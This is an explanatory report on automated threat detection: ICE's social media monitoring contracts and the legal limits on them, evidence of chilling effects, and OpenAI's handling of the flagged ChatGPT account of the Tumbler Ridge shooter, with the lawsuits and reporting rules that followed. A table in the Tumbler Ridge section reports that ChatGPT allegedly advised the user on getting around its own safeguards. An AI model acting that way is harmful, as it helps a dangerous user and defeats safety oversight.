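| Maximum value per year | $1.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Full-time staff | 1.9 to 3.6, depending on the year | About 15 on average |
| Bidders | 3 | 16 |

The wording changed little between the two contracts, but the staff at least quadrupled. Two or three people can do little more than check the most alarming posts, whereas fifteen can compile dossiers on many more of the people who post. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes a separate ICE proposal to have private contractors search social media around the clock.

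### What the sentiment ratings measure

Counting negative posts is a poor way to find threats. It would count "ICE should be abolished", which is harmless, and could miss "Can't wait to meet Officer Smith outside his house tonight", which might be a threat but contains no negative word. Real threats are also so rare among angry posts that nearly all alerts based on sentiment would be false.

The ratings could have a more innocent use. If anger rose suddenly after a shooting, ICE might send more guards to an office. It would need only totals for this kind of planning, so it could require the contractor to delete names and accounts unless a post contains a threat.

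DHS published a privacy assessment in August 2025 that approved continuous monitoring by OPR and Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's main investigative branch. According to YAC News, the assessment states that every search tool uses "threat-based keywords". If ICE followed this strictly, its contractors would never see most criticism. But the work statement calls for them to count negative references to ICE, which requires searching for posts about the agency, so the two documents are hard to reconcile.

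ICE will not notify people whose posts it collects. The assessment says that people can avoid collection only by ceasing to post or by restricting who can see their posts. Facebook users faced a similar choice over suicide detection, but ICE, unlike Facebook, can arrest people.

The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled these documents for an investigation published on 1 December 2026. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings. The documents show what ICE asked for and authorised, but not how much of it Amivero delivers or how accurately. YAC News, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026, reports that OPR's contractors do prepare daily reports and dossiers, and that OPR coordinated much of the agency's campaign against online critics.

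### DHS's defence

ICE has good reason to look for threats. In September 2025 a gunman fired on its office in Dallas, and two detainees died. A post that gives an officer's home address next to a call to kill him is a danger the agency shouldn't ignore, and it would miss some of these posts if it relied only on reports from the public.

DHS says it investigates threats against its officers and doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to expose them to harm. It calls the allegation that it wants to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE", and denies conducting mass surveillance. It also says death threats against its officers have risen by 8,000%, and assaults by 1,300%, since Trump returned to office.

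An 8,000% rise means 81 times as many death threats, which could be an increase from one to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. DHS withheld the annual count when reporters asked for it, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem is. A rise in threats justifies more effort to find threats, but it doesn't explain why ICE would need to count criticism.

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer who also served in the department under President Biden, told the Monitor that threats to officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* quotes Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at a privacy group, as saying that ICE appeared to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it doesn't like. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people under investigation for their posts, said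 that none of the cases came close to a true threat. Lawyers like Regan probably see an unusually large share of weak cases, since people who made real threats have more reason to keep quiet. DHS could answer the criticism by publishing how many of the people its agents visited had threatened violence.

### A visit to a polling place

In January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an ICE officer, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. After news organisations identified Ross, Paigelynne Gonyea of Syracuse, New York, posted his picture on Instagram with the comment "I think today is a great day for Jonathan to be indicted."

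On 23 June, while Gonyea worked at a polling place during the state's primaries, two federal officers gave her a written warning that she might have broken laws against publishing officers' personal information. ABC News' *Election worker says federal officers confronted her at polls* (2026) reports that the unsigned letter named OPR as the office responsible. She refused to sign it and has left the post up. The location seems to have been a coincidence, because an agent had phoned her beforehand and she had asked the officers to come inside, where she felt safer.

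A DHS spokesperson said Gonyea had committed a federal crime by posting an officer's address. The post did not include the officer's address, and DHS did not answer questions about why it considered the post doxxing. Gonyea denies ever posting the address. According to Maxwell, prosecutors have not charged her, and she has requested the records behind the warning.

The law that most directly covers doxxing of federal officers protects details such as home addresses, personal phone numbers and Social Security numbers, and applies only if someone publishes them intending to threaten or intimidate, or to help or encourage violence. A name, a photograph and a wish for an indictment don't meet that description. Unless DHS has unreleased evidence, this was a false alarm, and it had passed human review. Agents took five months to act, so they probably didn't consider it urgent.

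Nobody has shown that Amivero or its software found the post. A colleague of Ross's or an angry reader could have reported it. But the case shows what ICE may do once it connects a name to a critical post. The agent had said in a voicemail that Gonyea wasn't in any trouble, while another poll worker called the visit "a scare tactic".

### Where criticism ends and a threat begins

The First Amendment protects insulting and even hateful criticism of the government, but not "true threats", in which a speaker seriously expresses an intent to commit unlawful violence against somebody. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court held that this was political exaggeration, partly because the statement was conditional and the crowd had laughed.

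In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court added a test of the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which suggested that he was watching her. Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence.

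The Court chose recklessness as a compromise. If a speaker's own understanding didn't matter, people might avoid lawful speech for fear that a jury would misread it. If prosecutors had to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten the victim, more people who make real threats would escape conviction. Operators face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases when they set a threshold.

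A classifier can't settle the legal question from one post. Someone who writes "ICE agents will get what's coming to them" may mean a trial, an election defeat or a shooting. Reading the person's other posts or asking them could help an investigator decide, but a sentiment score is equally negative for all three meanings.

*Counterman* limits when the government can punish speech, but police can still investigate an ambiguous post without first proving that it is a true threat, and people have no general right to stop officials from reading their public posts. However, the First Amendment forbids the government to retaliate against protected speech. A home visit or a demand for someone's identity can be retaliation if the speech was the reason for it, even if no charge follows.

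### Three lawsuits

*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) makes such monitoring hard to challenge in court. In that case, people objected to the US Army's surveillance of lawful political activity. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't sue merely because the programme's existence made them afraid to speak. They had to show a specific harm, or a threat of one. That is difficult when the government doesn't tell people that it has recorded their posts.

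The plaintiffs in *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association, could cite arrests. In September 2025, after a trial, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the two associations, so it does not cover foreign students who belong to neither. If the government moves against an eligible member's immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless the government proves a legitimate reason.

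*UAW v. State Department* challenges the surveillance itself. Three unions whose members include teachers, university staff and graduate students sued in New York in October 2025. They allege that the government is using AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions it dislikes. To distinguish their case from *Laird*, they say the programme has already harmed them because frightened members have stopped taking part in union activities online. A ruling in their favour could restrict the surveillance as well as the arrests that follow it.

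In the third suit, four anonymous critics of ICE went to court in November 2026 to challenge subpoenas, or legal demands for records, that a federal grand jury had sent to Bluesky, X and Meta to identify them. Grand juries decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents the four, and its *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) describes the case as a class action against an investigation known as "Investigation 18". According to Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), the ACLU says the government has issued dozens of these subpoenas, and it has asked for a court order to block the effort.

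A subpoena is a reasonable way to identify someone who has threatened to kill an officer, and DHS said earlier demands arose from investigations into threats and doxxing. The case should therefore depend on what the four users wrote. If their posts contain only criticism, the government will need another reason to identify them.

### Evidence that people stopped speaking

Civil liberties groups had long predicted a chilling effect. The Brennan Center warned during Trump's first term that people hoping to enter the United States, and Americans who communicate with them, would avoid controversial topics online. Researchers have since tried to measure such effects, though mostly for other kinds of surveillance.

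The most direct evidence comes from the unions' complaint. Among surveyed members who knew about the monitoring, more than 60% in the United Auto Workers and more than 30% in the Communications Workers of America said they had changed their social media activity. Among noncitizens, who had the most to lose, the figures were over 80% and over 40%.

These surveys are good evidence that some people fell silent, but they don't reliably show how many. The percentages probably overstate the effect on members in general, because frightened members had more reason to answer and the figures leave out people who had never heard of the programme. The unions were also preparing a lawsuit that depended on showing harm. The large difference between the two unions suggests that no single percentage applies to everyone.

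Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia counted page views rather than relying on self-reports. He looked at 48 articles on terrorism-related topics, chosen from a list of keywords DHS used to monitor social media. Their combined traffic fell from about 3.0 million views a month to 2.2 million within two months of Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance, a drop of about 27%. Traffic to comparison articles on less sensitive topics did not fall in the same way.

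But the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have raised traffic just before the revelations, in which case part of the drop was a return to normal. Nobody knows which readers stayed away, or whether they were afraid. Publishing an opinion under one's own name is riskier than looking up an article, so the effect there might be stronger.

In a 2016 experiment, Stoycheff showed 255 American participants an invented Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State, after reminding a randomly chosen group of them that the government monitors online activity. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, those who were reminded were less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. Because the reminder was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference, rather than events in the news. But participants only said what they would do, and none of them risked deportation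 for their answers.

At the *AAUP* trial, noncitizen professors testified that they had given up protests, travel and political writing after seeing the arrests. Their accounts show that the arrests deterred lawful speech, but a few witnesses can't establish how common this is. Comparing the public posts of noncitizen and citizen students at the same universities before and after March 2025 would provide stronger evidence. If political posts fell much more among noncitizens than among citizens, but posts about sport did not, fear of the programme would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would need the students' consent, and those most afraid would probably refuse.

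The arrests, the news coverage and the monitoring also happened at the same time, so even that study couldn't measure how much of the silence was due to software. People can fear an AI system that hardly works, and one with many false alarms may even discourage more speech than an accurate one, because nobody can be sure which posts are safe.

### Britain's record of Prevent's critics

A British government unit has also recorded criticism of its own work, on a far smaller scale. Prevent is a programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists, partly by asking teachers, doctors and others to report those they worry about. *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) reports that the programme's Standards and Compliance Unit, which handles complaints, made 77 "observations" about critics between March 2024 and February 2025, mostly from X. Some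 were newspaper articles, and some concerned organisations such as Hope Not Hate, which campaigns against the far right.

Smith's organisation, Rights & Security International, obtained the records through a freedom of information request. The Home Office refused the request until the group appealed to the Information Commissioner's Office. The group doesn't know whether the unit used automated tools. Seventy-seven observations in a year is about three a fortnight, few enough for one person to collect by hand.

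The unit filed the posts as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims in them. This could be useful, because people Prevent has treated badly may complain on X without filling in a form. But the unit could investigate a complaint about a school or a police force without keeping a file on the person who made it. Smith found no explanation of what else the unit does with the records or who it shares them with, and he describes no visits to critics or attempts to identify anonymous ones.

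## Tumbler Ridge: an account flagged by OpenAI and not reported to police

The Tumbler Ridge case differs from most examples of automated detection because it involved private chats with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rather than public posts. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user who had described gun violence, reviewers read the chats, and the company closed the account without telling the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Companies rarely explain how they handled an alert about someone who later carried out an attack, but OpenAI has described much of what it did here.

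### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder reports that management decided against it, whereas Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that the group of employees did. OpenAI banned the account.

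McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she was 18 and that about 25 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

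In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. OpenAI has therefore admitted the central facts, but not that it broke the law or could have prevented the killings.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling the police | OpenAI admits it |
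| OpenAI failed to detect her second account | OpenAI admits it |
| About a dozen employees discussed telling the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| ChatGPT advised her on getting around its own safeguards | The magazine Mother Jones reported it |
| OpenAI is legally responsible for not telling the police | Plaintiffs allege it, and OpenAI wants the suits dismissed |

Nobody knows whether a referral would have stopped her. It would have given police eight months to act, whereas an alert about the Buffalo gunman's diary might have given them half an hour. But police had questioned the Buffalo gunman almost a year before his attack, and he still bought a rifle.

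### The old test and the new one

In June 2025, OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only if reviewers saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, quotes this wording. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026).

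OpenAI may have been right that the threat was not imminent, since the attack came eight months later. An imminence test suits emergencies, such as a man who writes that he is driving to his former wife's house with a gun. It works badly for attackers who prepare for months, because their plans may look distant for most of that time.

OpenAI still uses the words "imminent and credible", but it has changed the evidence reviewers need. O'Leary said that they can now refer an account even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary added that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

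That statement is hard to test, because OpenAI knew by then what Van Rootselaar had done. In a fair test, reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would read her chats mixed with those of similar users who had harmed nobody, and decide which accounts to refer to police. If they referred nearly all of them, the new rule would catch people like her only by also sending police to many others.

O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in use before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have found the attacker's. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. It would be an easy precaution whenever a company loosens its criteria, because reviewers have already read those chats.

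To illustrate the effect of a looser rule with invented numbers, suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent chats each year, and that 20 of these users will later attack someone.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 100 | 800 |
| Future attackers referred | 5 | 12 |
| Future attackers missed | 15 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 95 | 788 |
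| Share of referrals that are correct | 5% | 1.5% |

The looser rule finds seven more attackers and sends police to 693 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 99 for each extra attacker. Only 1% of the extra referrals are correct, compared with 1.5% overall, because the strict rule had already picked out the clearest cases. By the threshold formula in the first section, the change is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is more than 99 times as bad as a mistaken referral. Many people would accept that ratio if a mistake meant a short conversation with a police officer, but fewer would if it meant an arrest.

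OpenAI defended its original decision by citing the harm of false alarms. According to Edelson, the company told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. This is a reasonable concern, and the thirteen-year-old in Tennessee suffered much worse than distress. But it is as much a concern about how police should approach someone as about whether to inform the police. A call to the girl's parents or a visit with a mental health worker would have been gentler than the arrival of armed officers.

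Some responses don't involve the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. But a ban or suspension can make later detection harder, because the user may move to another account, as Van Rootselaar did, or to another company's chatbot.

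### What OpenAI's figures leave out

According to Constantin, OpenAI reported over 200 cases to the police or other authorities between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Meta reported making about 52 referrals a day to emergency services in 2025, but mainly for suicide risk, for which OpenAI has a separate policy. OpenAI reports threats to others but not self-harm, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the first publicised arrests.

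Scale is part of the reason. OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025, and KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. No country's police could visit even a small fraction of them every week, and many would stop confiding in ChatGPT if the police tried. OpenAI instead has ChatGPT show crisis lines and encourage people to contact someone they trust.

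The estimate comes from OpenAI's own analysis of chats, so it has the same weakness as other labels based on text. It can count a novelist working on a scene and miss someone at risk who asks only about the height of a bridge.

OpenAI has published even less about violence. It wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned or define the warning signs it looks for.

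As with Facebook's calls to the police, outsiders can't judge accuracy without knowing what officers found. Arrests alone would be a poor measure, since police can arrest innocent people and can calm dangerous ones without arresting them. It would be more useful to know how often officers found evidence of a plan, such as a weapon or a victim already receiving threats, and how often they found nothing.

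Missed cases are harder to count, but it can be done. After each serious attack, police could ask the main chatbot companies whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and what reviewers decided. In a few years the answers would show roughly how many attackers use chatbots in a way that someone could have noticed, and at which step the companies miss them. In Van Rootselaar's case the software flagged the account, but OpenAI decided not to refer it to police. Lowering the software's threshold, which OpenAI also promised to reassess, would not have changed that decision.

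OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular measure.

### Two men OpenAI reported

The first man was a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shooting her and then himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff. When officers checked on the woman, she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, as IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports, citing USA Today.

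He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody knows whether he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Still, the alert was correct in an important sense, because it led police to a woman he was already stalking. Officers could also compare the chats with what he had sent her, so the case did not depend on predicting what he would do.

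The second case is much less clear, although OpenAI linked to it as one of its successes. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the farmer was planning the murders, but if he wasn't, he was locked up for nearly two months and is, for now, kept away from his son because of a false alarm.

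In both cases, investigators reportedly received what the user wrote but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies can change the meaning of a message. "I'll shoot him at the gate" would be fiction if it answered a ChatGPT prompt for the next line of a thriller. The replies could also contain encouragement for a plan, which would be evidence against OpenAI. A company that reports someone to the police should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange so that officers can check the company's interpretation.

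Like OpenAI, Anthropic has made such reports. In October, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after the company reported a chat in which she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, in *You are never truly anonymous*).

### The lawsuits

Families and witnesses have sued OpenAI over the shooting. Thirty witnesses filed their suits in early September 2026, after talks between the two sides broke down. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

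Later that month the province itself sued OpenAI in California. Its central complaint was that OpenAI had failed to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the government (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

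On 19 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits. According to McIntyre, it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. This argument has some precedent. In 2002 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit in which parents of students killed in a Kentucky school shooting blamed the makers of games and films that the gunman enjoyed.

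The argument is strongest against claims that ChatGPT's answers encouraged or helped Van Rootselaar. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have phoned the police. That claim concerns what OpenAI's staff did after reading her messages, whereas the makers of the games in the Kentucky case had never heard of the gunman.

OpenAI also tried to keep the chats sealed but lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The chats are the best evidence of whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious danger, because "scenarios involving gun violence" could describe either a crime story or a rehearsal for a real attack.

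### Whether a therapist's duty to warn applies to a company

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

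California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Supporters of extending the duty to OpenAI can point out that people confide in ChatGPT much as they do in a therapist, and that OpenAI employs trained reviewers and consults mental health experts about difficult cases. Altman has argued that conversations with AI should be as confidential as those with a doctor or lawyer. If the law granted that confidentiality, it could reasonably include the same exceptions that apply to therapists.

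But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant. OpenAI's reviewers have only the text, written by one of hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never agreed to any kind of treatment. The claim could also fail because it requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said that if released he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he hadn't said which child. Unless Van Rootselaar named a person or at least a school, the plaintiffs may face the same obstacle.

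Canada's Supreme Court considered a related question in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which involved a psychiatrist who had examined a dangerous defendant at his lawyer's request. The court allowed the psychiatrist to break confidentiality if there was a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. A school's students could count as a group, but imminence would again be hard to establish. The ruling also concerned a professional's permission to disclose information and did not address whether companies have a duty to report it.

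### Liability for noticing

OpenAI faces these suits partly because it detected the account. A company that never monitored its users' chats would not have flagged the account, and its staff would not have debated whether to report it. If the plaintiffs win on the ground that OpenAI knew and did not tell the police, other companies may conclude that they are legally safer if they don't monitor chats.

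Reviewing users' content has exposed American internet companies to liability before. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication on its service because it hadn't reviewed the content. Four years later, another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its forums. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which among other things protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Courts have not settled whether it protects a chatbot company in a case like this.

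A duty to report what a company finds doesn't stop every company from looking, but companies that look less have less to report. American law, for example, requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI evidently searches anyway, since it filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Apple, which dropped a plan to scan photos in its cloud storage, filed only 267 in all of 2023.

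A court could instead judge a company by what a careful company should have noticed, as courts do for therapists under *Tarasoff*. Companies could then no longer avoid liability by not monitoring conversations. But this would pressure every chatbot company to scan private conversations and report doubtful cases to avoid lawsuits. American law already lets companies disclose messages in an emergency if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger, so a mistaken referral carries little legal risk. With heavy liability for missed cases and almost none for false alarms, a company would set its reporting threshold far too low to be fair to the people it reports.

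Some evidence also suggests that duties to warn can backfire. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts, or therapists may avoid patients who have them. The estimate could also reflect other differences between the states that adopted such laws and those that didn't, and it doesn't apply directly to chatbots, which can't turn users away as a clinic can. But people who know that ChatGPT may report them could similarly stop telling it their plans.

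A better rule would protect a company that looks for threats, follows a published procedure and records its reasons, even if its judgment turns out to be wrong. The company would lose that protection if it ignored a clear threat or had no procedure. Under that rule, the Tumbler Ridge suits would depend on how well OpenAI handled the alert, not on the fact that it had one.

### Europe's duty to report and Canada's response

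In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store information for their users. If such a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

| | OpenAI's referral rule | Article 18 |
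|---|---|---|
| Source | Company policy, which OpenAI can change | Law, enforceable by fines |
| Trigger | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety |
| Must the danger be imminent? | Yes, though reviewers have more discretion than in 2025 | No |
| Suicide risk | No referral to police | Not covered, unless a crime is involved |

Article 18 requires a company to report a massacre it thinks is likely next year, but OpenAI's rule might not. Article 18 would not necessarily have covered the June 2025 chats, because descriptions of violence don't always create a suspicion that a crime is likely. It also isn't clear that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes transparency reports under the Act, so the Act covers at least part of its service.

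The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users, and a service doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily investigates illegal content. The preamble adds that the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. But the duty to report begins only once a company is aware, so a company can avoid it by not looking for such content.

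Canada had no equivalent in June 2025. Its proposed Online Harms Act had lapsed that January, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The bill was aimed at social media and excluded private messages, so it probably would not have applied to Van Rootselaar's chats.

After the shooting, federal ministers summoned OpenAI, and O'Leary committed the company to setting up a direct contact with Canadian police, improving its detection of returning users, and working with the government on its referral criteria. These are useful steps, but OpenAI could abandon them without breaking any law. *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that in September Sharma was still calling for "strong national safeguards".

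If Canada adopts a reporting duty, it could improve on Article 18 by requiring companies to publish how many people they report and what police find. It should also define the trigger for reporting more narrowly than "suspicion", because companies that can be fined for not reporting will tend to report too many people.

### Objections on privacy grounds

Privacy advocates object that detecting one dangerous user requires software to scan everyone's conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and resentments that they would never post publicly. OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access to flagged material and work under confidentiality rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also describes appeals against bans but mentions none against referrals to police. A person may learn of a referral only when the police arrive.

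A second objection is that referrals bypass the courts. When police ask OpenAI for a user's data, the company requires valid legal process unless there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). When OpenAI approaches the police, its own staff decide what counts as an emergency, and APPSO notes that no outside body supervises these decisions. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests, or about 87 a quarter. It made more than twice that many referrals in the third quarter, so it now probably brings cases to the police more often than they request chats.

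British Columbia's privacy commissioner has demanded documents about the Tumbler Ridge account, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the demand, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A regulator with access to the documents could judge whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar and whether it handled other users' chats lawfully.

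The third objection, raised by APPSO, is that fear of surveillance may lead people who want help with violent thoughts to censor themselves. Someone who writes "I keep imagining hurting my brother and it scares me" is asking for help, and most people who write this will never hurt anyone. If OpenAI wants them to keep writing, it has to tell them plainly what it reports, and its reviewers have to distinguish messages like this from plans to hurt someone.
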